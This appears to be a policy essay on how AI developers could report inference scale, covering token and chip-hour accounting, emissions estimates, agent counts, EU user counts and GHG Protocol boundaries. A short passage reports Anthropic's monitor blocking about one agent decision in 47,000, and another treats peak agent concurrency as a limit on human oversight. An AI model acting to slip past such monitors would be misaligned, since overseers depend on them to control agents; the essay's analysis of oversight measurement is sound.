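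The approximation leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the ones before it. In a standard design, attention adds about 4 × l × d × L operations per token, where l is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and L is the number of earlier tokens. A model with 80 layers and a d of 10,000 has about 100 billion parameters. For that model, attention adds less than 2% to the operations needed for the next token when there are 1,000 earlier tokens, and 160% when there are 100,000. Many newer models use forms of attention that need fewer operations, so the correction differs from one model to another.

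Cached input causes the opposite error, overcounting. An agent typically resends its whole history to the model at every step, and the provider can store the results of processing that history and reuse them. A developer that counted 2N operations for each resent token would include operations that were never performed.

The 2N estimate also omits discarded drafts. To speed up generation, developers often have a small model draft the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once. Drafted tokens that fail the check never reach the customer. If the large model processes five tokens and delivers three, it performs two thirds more operations per delivered token than 2N, before counting the small model's work. Developers accept the extra operations because the answer arrives sooner and the chips are free for the next request.

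For short chats, an estimate of 2N FLOP per token is probably close enough for a regulator's purposes. For agents, it can be far too low because their inputs are long, or far too high because they reuse most of those inputs. A reporting standard would therefore need separate counts of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and some indication of input length.

### From operations to chips

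Batching, or processing many customers' requests together, can greatly reduce GPU-hours while hardly changing the number of operations. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory. If a model uses all of its 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, an H100 takes about 30 milliseconds to read them and about 0.2 milliseconds, at its rated speed, to do the arithmetic for one token. A chip that served one customer at a time would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. Serving 100 customers together lets them share each reading, which cuts the chip time per token to about a hundredth.

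Large batches tend to slow each customer's answer, and some customers will pay for faster ones. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI began offering its GPT-6 Astra model at up to eight times the usual speed for six times the standard price. A developer that moved customers to such a service would earn more for the same number of tokens and roughly the same number of operations. Its GPU-hours would probably rise too, if the extra speed came from smaller batches.

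Developers also have to add up hours on very different chips. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, while the chipmaker Cerebras handles some of OpenAI's inference. Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that OpenAI now also uses its own Jalapeño chips. One of these chips may do as much computation in an hour as another does in several, so a plain sum of GPU-hours would be a poor measure of compute.

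H100-equivalents are meant to make different chips comparable, but no single ratio between two chips holds for all work. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100 and reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast. For processing long inputs, where arithmetic is usually the limit, an H200 is worth about one H100. For generating output, where memory is often the limit, it is worth up to 1.4. A developer with 100,000 H200s could justify reporting either 100,000 or about 140,000 H100-equivalents. The largest models run across many chips, so the speed of the links between chips also matters. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026, Epoch AI) compares chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

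Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish its conversion ratios with its figures. Readers could then see what each company had assumed, but the totals of companies using different ratios still wouldn't be comparable. It would be better for the regulator to set one table of ratios, perhaps with separate columns for reading input and generating output, and to collect the original hours by chip type so that it could recalculate old totals when the table changed.

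Emissions accountants face a similar difficulty with methane, which traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but leaves the air sooner. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and about 80 over 20 years. Both figures are correct, but most reporting rules specify the 100-year one, and companies use it even where the shorter period might matter more. A table of conversion factors for chips would be harder to maintain because new chips and new ways of running models arrive every few months.

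### Published token counts

Companies publish token counts more readily than any other measure of inference. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company's own models were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through direct use of its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, after growing 40% in three months. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

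Other recent figures cover different things:

- Google's Gemini 4 Neon model, launched on 18 November 2026, had processed 100 trillion API tokens by 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That averages about 6 trillion a day.
- OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, or nearly 20 trillion a day. The figure comes from EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026).
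- China as a whole used more than 140 trillion tokens a day by July, as Hale (2026), in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*, reported.

Google's API figure leaves out its Gemini app, which has more than a billion monthly users, and a request sent through OpenRouter to a Google model could appear in both companies' counts. The figures therefore do not establish that China used three times as many tokens as Google, or that OpenRouter was nearly half Google's size. Model size matters even more when estimating compute from token counts. At the rates in the worked example, 46 trillion tokens a day would occupy about 530,000 chips if they all came from a model with 100 billion active parameters, but only 53,000 if the model had 10 billion.

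The mix of tokens can make as much difference. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, gives an uncached input token 0.30 of the energy of an output token, and a cached one 0.05. The formula for "effective" tokens is

T = (output + 0.30 × uncached input + 0.05 × cached input) / 1.339.

The divisor is there because the underlying energy measurements already include the energy used to read the test inputs. Without the divisor, the formula would count that energy twice.

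Suppose two developers each report 1 trillion tokens a day. The first serves ordinary requests, and its tokens are half output and half uncached input, which gives 485 billion effective tokens. The second runs coding agents, and its tokens are 90% cached input, 8% uncached input and 2% output, which gives 66 billion effective tokens. If both use the same kind of model, the first developer's traffic uses about seven times as much energy as the second's.

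These weights are better for estimating energy than for counting operations. An uncached input token takes about as much arithmetic as an output token, but it uses less energy because a chip can process a whole input at once and use its circuits more fully. A regulator who used the 0.30 weight to count operations would undercount them for a developer whose customers submit long documents. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, add another error, though *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes it as smaller than most of the others.

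Counting messages would be less accurate than counting tokens, because a model that reasons at length before answering may write many times more text than the customer sees. Where only message counts are available, Llopis-Garcia assumes that a reasoning reply uses 25 times as many output tokens as an ordinary one, with a range of 10 to 50. Billed tokens already include the hidden reasoning, so a developer with its own logs doesn't need this assumption.

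### Turning activity into tonnes

Two 2026 methods for estimating the emissions from AI use are intended for companies that buy AI services. Both rank the possible measures of activity in tiers, and a customer uses a lower tier when it can't get better data.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* has three. The lowest multiplies spending by an average for the data-processing industry, 0.134 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per dollar. The middle tier starts from tokens:

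electricity = (I × a + O × b) × PUE

In this formula, I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens, and a and b are the energy used per token of each kind. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The suggested defaults for a and b for a large cloud company are 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 per 1,000 output tokens. The method multiplies the electricity by a factor for the local grid to get emissions, then adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware and, on a separate line, from training the model. In the top tier, the provider supplies its own figure per token.

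The paper tries all three on an invented financial company that spends $100,000 a year on 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens. The spending tier gives an estimate of 13.4 tonnes. Token counts, combined with a single average energy figure and a national grid factor, give 9.1 tonnes. Using separate energy figures for input and output tokens and a regional grid factor lowers the estimate to 5.4 tonnes. Google's published figures, used as a stand-in for a real provider's report, lower it to 4.5 tonnes.

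Llopis-Garcia defines four main tiers. The lowest again uses spending, the next converts messages or user accounts into tokens, and the third uses exact token counts. The highest is for a provider's carbon figure for a customer's own use, but it is empty at present because no major provider offers independently assured figures of this kind for each model or service. A customer that has reserved chips uses the contracted chip-hours instead, including any it leaves idle.

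This method also separates models by size and electricity by region. Emissions per token vary twelvefold between size classes and ninefold between regions. In the worked examples, a firm of 200 people causes 8.5 kilograms of emissions a year, while 50 developers using coding agents on a mid-sized model cause 2.1 tonnes. Each developer causes about a thousand times as much as each person at the firm, so counting users would be a very poor substitute for counting tokens.

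The two methods disagree widely even when the token count is exact. Llopis-Garcia's factor for a mid-sized model is 0.039 kilograms per million billed tokens on an average world grid. For the invented financial company's 17.6 billion tokens, that gives about 0.7 tonnes, roughly an eighth of the other paper's 5.4. Part of the gap comes from training. The higher estimate includes 1.8 tonnes as the company's share of training emissions, assuming the model processes 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime. The choice of grid doesn't explain the gap, since the world average is dirtier than the American region in the example.

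Another part may come from double counting. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* derives its energy defaults from Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median prompt, and assumes that such a prompt has about 500 tokens. At the invented company's three-to-one mix of input to output, the default rates give exactly 0.24 watt-hours for 500 tokens. Google's figure already includes data-centre overhead, but the formula multiplies by overhead again. Nobody has tested Llopis-Garcia's factor against metered energy, and the paper calls it the low end of its range.

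Estimates have been further off than this when providers published no figures. An outside estimate put a medium Gemini prompt at 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours, seven to nine times Google's figure for its median prompt, although the two prompts may not be comparable. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, laboratory tests can overstate inference energy by 4 to 20 times, mainly because they process one request at a time and lack the efficiencies of a large service.

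*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) traces the best-known figure, 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request, to a chance remark. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. A later estimate took Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search and multiplied it by ten. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and the search figure was 14 years old. Of the 100 news articles in the paper's sample, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison, and only 5 explicitly urged caution or called for transparency.

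Estimates of training emissions have been both too high and too low. A 2019 study estimated that one unusually large automated search for a model design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the lifetime emissions of five cars. Journalists applied that figure to AI training in general, although the same study included runs that emitted less than 12 kilograms. Meta later reported 11,390 tonnes for training in its Llama 3 series, about 40 times the "five cars" figure. It also reported a total of zero for the same GPU-hours after accounting for its purchases of renewable electricity.

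A customer needs tiers because it can't see the provider's machines, but a frontier developer can see its own and should have to report tokens and chip-hours from its logs rather than estimate them from revenue. Estimating compute from spending would be reasonable only for services the developer buys from another company that won't disclose the compute they use. Even then the error could be large, since Llopis-Garcia finds that a spending-based factor gives 1.7 to 12.3 times the physical estimate of emissions.

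### Rules for counting

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven accounting principles for model development. A standard for inference could adopt most of them but would have to change some.

Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses, even for unnecessary steps. This includes multiplications by zero and versions of a model that the developer later abandons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving out repeated calculations and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues reply that this would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories. They point to DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model without including the stronger model whose outputs had helped to train it. For inference, the same principle would count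 the compute used for rejected drafts, failed requests and the smaller models that screen inputs for misuse.

Two of the exemptions proposed by Casper and colleagues suit inference reporting less well. The first leaves out the compute used to create free, openly available models and data, since a developer often can't find out how much others used. That makes sense for development, but a company that runs someone else's open model uses its own chips, so that compute belongs in its inference total. The second exempts work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a compute threshold doesn't discourage safety testing. A reporting duty without a cap would do little to discourage it. Reports would be more useful if they included safety work on a separate line, because readers will want to know how much of it there is.

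The principles also allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, provided the developer explains them in an itemised report that auditors can check. An itemised inference report could list the three kinds of token for each model and the GPU-hours for each type of chip. Many developers treat the number of active parameters as a trade secret, so they could give it to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator could calculate the number of operations itself.

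Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can lower one without lowering the other. Replacing human-written data with model-generated data, for example, lowers cost but uses much more compute. The prices of OpenAI's fast and standard services show that cost and compute can also diverge for inference, so revenue alone should not determine which companies must report.

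The final recommendation is to revise the method regularly, perhaps every three or six months. For inference, revisions would cover the chip ratios, the treatment of cached tokens and the correction for long inputs. Figures from before and after a revision would not be directly comparable. The GHG Protocol deals with this by requiring companies to recalculate emissions for their base year, the year against which they measure progress, when a change of method makes a significant difference. AI developers would need a similar rule and would have to keep their original logs long enough to follow it.

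## Counting agents and users

A developer can read tokens and GPU-hours from its logs, but to count agents it must first decide where one agent ends and another begins, which the software doesn't determine. An agent is a model that a program calls repeatedly, each time with a longer record of the work so far. The program can pause the work, copy the record or split the work among forty new agents within a second. Two engineers at one company could look at the same servers and correctly report different totals, such as 1,000 and 41,000 agents.

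### Possible counts

A reporting rule could ask for any of four quantities:

- Runs started: how many times in a period a person or a program gives a model a goal and sets it to work.
- Concurrent agents: how many runs are in progress at the same moment, either on average or at the peak.
- Agent-hours: the running time of all agents added together, so that ten agents working for an hour make ten agent-hours.
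- Actions: the steps agents take with tools, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message.

The rule would also have to cover sub-agents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of its work. A developer can count each sub-agent separately, or count a parent agent and all its sub-agents as one.

Suppose that an agent works for ten minutes, asks its user a question, waits eight hours overnight for the reply and then works for ten minutes more. A second agent works for an hour and meanwhile hands parts of the job to forty others, which take half an hour each. A scheduled job starts an agent every five minutes, day and night, to check that a website is working, and each check takes 30 seconds. With invented numbers of actions, one day's counts would be:

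| Count | Agent that waits overnight | Agent that starts forty others | Scheduled job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 1 | 1 or 41 | 288 |
| Most agents at once | 1 | 1 or 41 | 1 |
| Agent-hours | 0.3 or 8.3 | 1 or 21 | 2.4 |
| Actions | 40 | 40 or 840 | 576 |

Counting the wait gives the waiting agent 25 times as many agent-hours. It uses almost no computing power while it waits, since the program can store its record and free the chip for someone else. A security official might still want to know about the agent, because it may keep its passwords and permissions, and an intruder who answered its question could restart it.

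Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents that delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents. If a developer counts only parent agents, a person who supervises one agent looks the same in its report as a person who supervises a parent and 40 sub-agents. If it counts every sub-agent, its total can jump when engineers change how the software divides up a job, even if the job stays the same.

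The scheduled job has by far the most runs, but on average only a tenth of an agent is working at any given time. A programmer could also rewrite the job as a single agent that sleeps between checks. It would then count as one run a day and, if sleeping time is included, 24 agent-hours a day.

The number of actions changes least of the four counts in these cases, because waiting adds none and dividing a job adds only a few. But the amount of work done by a single action varies enormously. An agent can delete 10,000 files in 10,000 actions, one file at a time, or in perhaps two, by writing and running a short script.

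Emissions accountants have a similar problem with vehicles. The number of lorries a haulier owns is a poor guide to its emissions, so they use the fuel burned or, where fuel records are missing, the distance driven. The number of agents is like the size of the fleet, and agent-hours are the closest equivalent to distance.

### How starts, duration and concurrency fit together

Runs started, concurrent agents and agent-hours are mathematically linked. Suppose that over a period of T hours, agents start at an average rate of λ an hour and each runs for W hours on average. There are then λT runs, which together take λTW agent-hours. The same total must equal the average number of agents at work, L, multiplied by the length of the period. So LT = λTW, and therefore

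L = λW.

The average number of agents running at once equals the rate at which runs start times their average duration. This is Little's law, for which John Little published a general proof in 1961, and operations researchers use it for shop queues and hospital beds. It holds even if runs start at very uneven intervals and vary greatly in length. The measurement period only has to be long enough that runs in progress at its start or end make little difference.

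A developer that starts 600,000 agent runs a day starts 25,000 an hour on average. If each run lasts two hours, an average of 50,000 agents are running at once, for a total of 1.2 million agent-hours a day.

The peak may be much higher than the average. If customers ran all that work during eight office hours, about 150,000 agents would be running in those hours and none for the rest of the day, but the 24-hour average would still be 50,000.

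An average of 50,000 could also come from 72 million one-minute runs a day, or from 50,000 agents running continuously. A regulator would regard these very differently, since agents that work for longer can complete harder tasks, as AISI found in tests with larger token budgets. The developer would therefore have to report at least two of the three quantities in the formula. If it reported all three and they didn't satisfy the formula, the regulator would know that the developer had made an error or changed a definition partway through.

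Counting sub-agents can greatly increase the number of agents a developer reports. Suppose that one in twenty of the 600,000 runs starts forty sub-agents that each work for half an hour. That adds 1.2 million sub-agents and 600,000 agent-hours a day. A developer that counts each sub-agent as a separate run would have 1.8 million runs a day, averaging one hour each, so it would report 75,000 agents at work at once. If every run started forty sub-agents, the figure would be 550,000. A developer that counts only parent agents would report 50,000 in both cases.

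If agents spend half of each two-hour run waiting for people to reply, the number working at any moment falls from the original 50,000 to 25,000.

A regulator couldn't avoid these choices by estimating the number of agents from the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6 times in a year, and growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. The same computing capacity could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

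### Anthropic's September 2026 snapshot

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published some of the most detailed figures yet on a developer's use of its own agents. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for leading developers to coordinate on slowing down.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The figure excludes agents on its other internal platforms and all agents run by customers.

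Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, which helps test what "at once" might mean. An average of 30,000 agents throughout the month would make about 22 million agent-hours, so a billion decisions would be one per agent every 80 seconds. That seems slow for software that can run several commands in a minute. There are several possible explanations, each implying a different amount of work: many of the agents may have been waiting for people or for long-running programs, the 30,000 may be closer to a peak than to an average, or the billion decisions may leave some agents out.

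Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month and nearly 700 a day. Anthropic has published both the rate and the total it applies to, and both are needed to calculate expected incidents. But 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese news report, warns against reading the rate as a measure of errors or dangerous behaviour. A monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones, and a better monitor might block more even if the agents behaved the same.

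The company also published an index of how far AI has automated its research and development. The index adapts a grading scale from Epoch AI, which rates work by how much of it people still do:

- At the "AI collaborates" level, people and AI share the work. More than 90% of the tasks had reached this level or a higher one by August.
- At the "AI leads" level, a person can give a high-level instruction, and the AI does most of the work while people supervise. About 26% of the work had reached this level in August, up from less than 1% in February.
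- At the top of the scale, AI works with full autonomy. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached it.

The index records who led each piece of work, which can't be inferred from a count of agents. The 30,000 agents could all be running routine tests, or a few hundred of them could be doing most of the important research. But two graders may well disagree about who led a piece of work, whereas two programs that apply the same rule to the same logs will count the same number of runs.

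The compute figures cover a single week, 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to 杨, it is the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that AI-driven research used.

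The first reading is more likely because it makes both numbers safety shares, one for all research and one for AI-driven research, which a reader can compare directly. It would mean that safety gets twice as large a share of AI-driven research as of research overall. On the second reading, the 12% is the share of research compute that goes to AI-driven work, regardless of whether that work concerns safety. A reporting form could prevent this confusion by requiring companies to state the numerator and denominator of every percentage.

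A week is also a short sample, since one large training run could change the shares. Because the compute shares are for July and the agent count is for August, nobody can use the two together to work out how much compute an agent used.

### OpenAI's figures on its own staff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's snapshot, uses a different measure. It adds up the running time of the agents that OpenAI's research staff use and divides it into eight-hour workdays. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

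The ratio is equivalent to 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or 24.8 agent-hours, for each researcher who worked that day. Because agents can run all night, those hours can be spread over a full day, which averages about one agent at work at any moment per researcher rather than a team of three.

Running time isn't output either, though the two are easy to confuse. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the agents produce more than three days of "research output" for each human day. An agent that spends six hours on a bug without fixing it adds as much running time as one that fixes it in six hours, or one that spends six hours on a job another agent would finish in one.

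OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once. It uses each person's daily peak and includes sub-agents, so a researcher whose single agent briefly starts three more counts the same as one who keeps four separate projects going all day. The number is rising, but that could be because researchers are delegating more work, because software is creating more sub-agents, or both.

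These figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. If OpenAI had 2,000 people in its research organisation (an invented number), its ratio would imply about 2,000 agents at once on a working day, a fifteenth of Anthropic's figure. Different definitions could explain much of that gap. Anthropic's figure is for a platform and covers engineering as well as research. OpenAI's is for a department, including managers and infrastructure staff, and covers most of the department's use of coding agents.

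OpenAI also reports spending, at the prices customers pay. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. That spread is another reason not to measure agents' work by counting their users.

A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. The update's best-known figure covers research tasks that staff gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. In October, agents completed 46% of these tasks without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users.

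The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the 46% as a share of delegated tasks. Researchers choose what to delegate. They may keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, and they may delegate harder ones as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. About half of these tasks did not end in unaided success, which matters more for counting runs. A count of runs started includes all the failures, so if people retry after a failure, worse agents will produce a higher count.

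An episode at OpenAI shows why a company should break its figures down by model. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models in a set of reinforcement learning workloads fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. A regulator who received just the total would have missed a major change in which models the company was running, and a total for agents could hide the same kind of change.

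### Counting people under EU law

Counting people is an older problem, and the EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already requires it. At least every six months, every online platform and search engine above a modest size must publish its average monthly active recipients in the EU over the previous six months. Once a service reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate it as "very large". The service must then assess the risks it creates for society and pay for independent audits, among other duties.

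Under the DSA, an active recipient of a search engine is someone who has submitted a query and seen results. According to the preamble, services should, where possible, count a person who uses both the website and the app as one recipient. They may leave out bots if they can do so without tracking individuals further, and they don't have to track anyone just to produce the number. The count is therefore always partly an estimate, and companies have gone to court over these counts.

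Zalando, a German online fashion shop, published a count of about 83 million users and then contested its designation. It argued that only about 30 million should count, because the law covers platforms that carry other sellers' offers and many of its customers had bought Zalando's own goods. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, ruling that it could count all of Zalando's visitors because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen other sellers' offers.

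A week later, the same court annulled the Commission's decisions on supervision fees for Meta and TikTok. The fees depended on user numbers, and the court held that the Commission had set out its counting method in the wrong kind of legal act. It did not find the method itself unsound. A law on AI reporting could avoid that dispute by stating who decides the counting rules and in what kind of legal act.

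ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest tier. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold. The number was not in dispute, but the Commission still had to decide whether a service that writes its own answers is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because classification should depend on what a service does for its users, not on whether it returns a list of links.

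The Commission agreed. On 31 August 2026 it placed ChatGPT in the "very large" tier for search engines, and put Reddit and Roblox in the matching tier for platforms. That brought the number of designated services to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). By then OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly recipients, about a third more than the previous autumn. As of early December the extra duties do not yet apply, since the compliance deadline is the end of the month (PPC Land, 2026). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

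Even though a company calculated this figure under a legal definition, news reports disagree on what it counts. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* describes the 159.1 million as recipients of ChatGPT search. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) describes them as monthly active users of ChatGPT. Someone who only asked the chatbot to improve a letter, with no web search, would count as a ChatGPT user but presumably not as a search user, so the total for ChatGPT as a whole is probably higher.

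Adding up the users of several services also counts some people more than once. PPC Land gives the three newly designated services, ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, a combined reach of 262.9 million. That is the sum of three separate figures, so a teenager who uses all three services is counted three times. A regulator that added up the users of five frontier developers would make the same mistake, and the overcount would be larger if many people use more than one chatbot.

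The figure was also old when the Commission used it. It is an average for the six months to March 2026, and the midpoint of that period was eight months before the designation. The delay did no harm in this case because ChatGPT was far above the threshold. But when a service grows by a third in half a year, a six-month average lags well behind the current number.

The EU's AI Act uses different counts for a different purpose. The Commission can designate a model as posing "systemic risk" even if its training fell below the Act's compute threshold, and Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider. Most of the criteria concern the model itself, such as its parameters, training data and benchmark results, but two concern its users:

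- The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.
- It also considers the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

Reaching 10,000 businesses establishes one of the factors the Commission weighs when deciding whether a model has systemic risk, but it is not sufficient by itself. The number is a crude measure of reach, since a freelance translator and a bank with 50,000 staff each count as one business user. A company that uses the model through a reseller's software may not be registered with the developer.

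The counts of registered users and active recipients can differ widely for the same product. An account that somebody opened in 2023 and never used again is still registered. A visitor who asks a question without logging in can be an active recipient without being registered. Neither law counts agents, so a person who runs forty of them around the clock is one user under both.

### Counts that could be standardised

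Active agent-hours, with each sub-agent counted individually, are the best candidate for a main figure. An agent would be active while its model is producing output or a program it started is running, and inactive while it waits for a person or another agent. Under this rule, the agent that waits overnight contributes 20 minutes, and the one that starts forty others contributes 21 hours. If software divides an hour's work between two sub-agents that take half an hour each, the total is still one hour. Dividing the total by the number of hours in the period gives the average number of agents at work, so developers wouldn't need to report that separately.

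Agent-hours can understate use when a developer serves a model at several times the usual speed, because its agents do the same work in fewer hours. Developers should therefore report each model's agent-hours alongside the tokens its agents used. If hours fell but tokens did not, that would suggest faster service rather than less use.

Reports should also include peak concurrency, the highest number of agents active at once, because an average doesn't show it and it affects oversight. A company with enough staff to monitor 5,000 agents may not be able to monitor 50,000 during an hour-long peak. The standard could require the developer to count active agents once a minute and report the highest count in the period and when it occurred. The developer could list waiting agents that still hold permissions on a separate line for security officials.

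The developer should report how many runs people or schedules started and, separately, how many sub-agents ran, with both counts grouped by duration. Separate counts would distinguish sub-agents from the runs that started them, and the duration bands would let a regulator tell a million website checks from a million day-long projects. Keeping the necessary records is feasible. In the log that Dean and Larsen propose, each research job would link to the agent that started it and to any agents and jobs it started. Their plan asks for these links only for internal work, so a standard that covered customers' agents would have to extend them.

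The standard would also need a rule for when a run ends. OpenAI found that more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If every human message began a new run, these tasks would be counted as several short runs, and the figures would understate agents' capacity for sustained work. A better rule would end a run when the agent finishes, the user cancels it, or a fixed time, say 24 hours, passes without activity. The developer could report separately how long agents typically work between human messages.

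Actions are harder to standardise, and Anthropic's "decisions" may not match what another company's monitor would count. A single figure for all actions would mostly count file searches, so a regulator could start with a few kinds of action that have clear effects outside the agent's own workspace, such as sending a message, making a payment or changing software that other people use. For these, developers could report the total, the number that monitors blocked and the number that a person approved in advance.

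Developers could count users by the DSA's method but report monthly figures instead of a six-month average. They would report active accounts for each product and count consumers, business customers and their own staff separately. The standard should not use registered accounts as a measure of scale, because they accumulate whether or not anyone uses the service. It should not use agent-workdays either, because the unit suggests a comparison with human labour that the figures can't support.

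Developers could produce all of these counts for their own staff and for agent products that they run themselves. They know less about agents that customers build on the API, because the customer's software decides when an agent starts and stops, and the developer receives only a stream of separate calls. Two hundred calls might come from one agent or from two hundred. The developer could often estimate the number of agents well, because calls that share a long history probably come from the same agent. It could group the calls as they arrive and save only the tally, not the text, so the method would also work for customers whose contracts forbid the developer to store their data. The developer should report these estimates separately from the exact counts, together with the rule it used to group the calls.

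## Whose activity counts

A single agent run can involve four companies. One trained the model, another owns the chips, a third sells access to the model through its cloud service, and a fourth makes the app the customer uses. Unless a standard specifies which of them counts the run, their reports will count some runs more than once and miss others.

Under the GHG Protocol, a company decides which businesses and sites to report on, called its organisational boundary, and separately decides which emissions to count there. It sorts those emissions into three scopes.

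### One joint venture, three totals

Besides equity share and operational control, the Protocol allows companies to set the organisational boundary by financial control. A company using this method counts all emissions from operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit. Partners who share financial control each count their equity share of the emissions.

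WBCSD, the business coalition that helped launch the Protocol, compares the three methods using an invented chemicals group, Holland Industries. Holland owns 83% of an American subsidiary, which owns half of a joint venture called BGB. The other partner, Rearden, runs the venture, and the partners share financial control. If BGB emits 100,000 tonnes a year and Rearden holds its half outright, the two companies would report:

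| Method | Holland (tonnes) | Rearden (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 41,500 | 50,000 |
| Financial control | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Operational control | 0 | 100,000 |

Under equity share, Holland counts 83% of 50%, and the missing 8,500 tonnes belong to the American subsidiary's other shareholders.

The larger errors come from mixing methods. If Holland uses financial control and Rearden uses operational control, their reports add up to 150,000 tonnes. If they swap methods, the total is 50,000. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* notes that a company without financial control of a venture would consider its share under Scope 3's investments category. But the Protocol's 2004 standard makes Scope 3 optional, so that share may not appear anywhere.

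When WBCSD published the standard, BP reported by equity share and Shell by operational control, so their totals were not directly comparable. Under the standard, companies may use different methods in voluntary reports if they disclose which one they used, but not in trading schemes or certain mandatory programmes. Governments usually prefer operational control because the operator is the party they can hold to the rules.

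The scopes prevent a different kind of overlap. In another of WBCSD's examples, a generator produces 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and emits 20 tonnes. A trader buys the electricity and sells it to a utility, which loses 5 megawatt-hours in its wires and sells 95 to a final customer. The generator reports 20 tonnes in Scope 1. The utility reports 1 tonne in Scope 2 for the electricity it lost and 19 in Scope 3 for the electricity it sold. The customer reports 19 tonnes in Scope 2 and may add 1 in Scope 3. The trader may report all 20 as optional information.

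Those figures total 80 tonnes, four times what the generator emitted. But the Scope 1 figures total 20 tonnes, as do the Scope 2 figures. The Protocol defines these two scopes so that no two companies report the same emissions in the same scope, as long as they draw their organisational boundaries by the same method.

### Six ways of running a model

Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, find that corporate scopes give limited guidance when an AI service spans several organisations. They call for new methods to divide its emissions among everyone from the model's trainer to the maker of the app. For deployment scale, operational control is probably the best starting point, because the company that decides what a set of chips does has the logs and could move the chips from serving customers to research.

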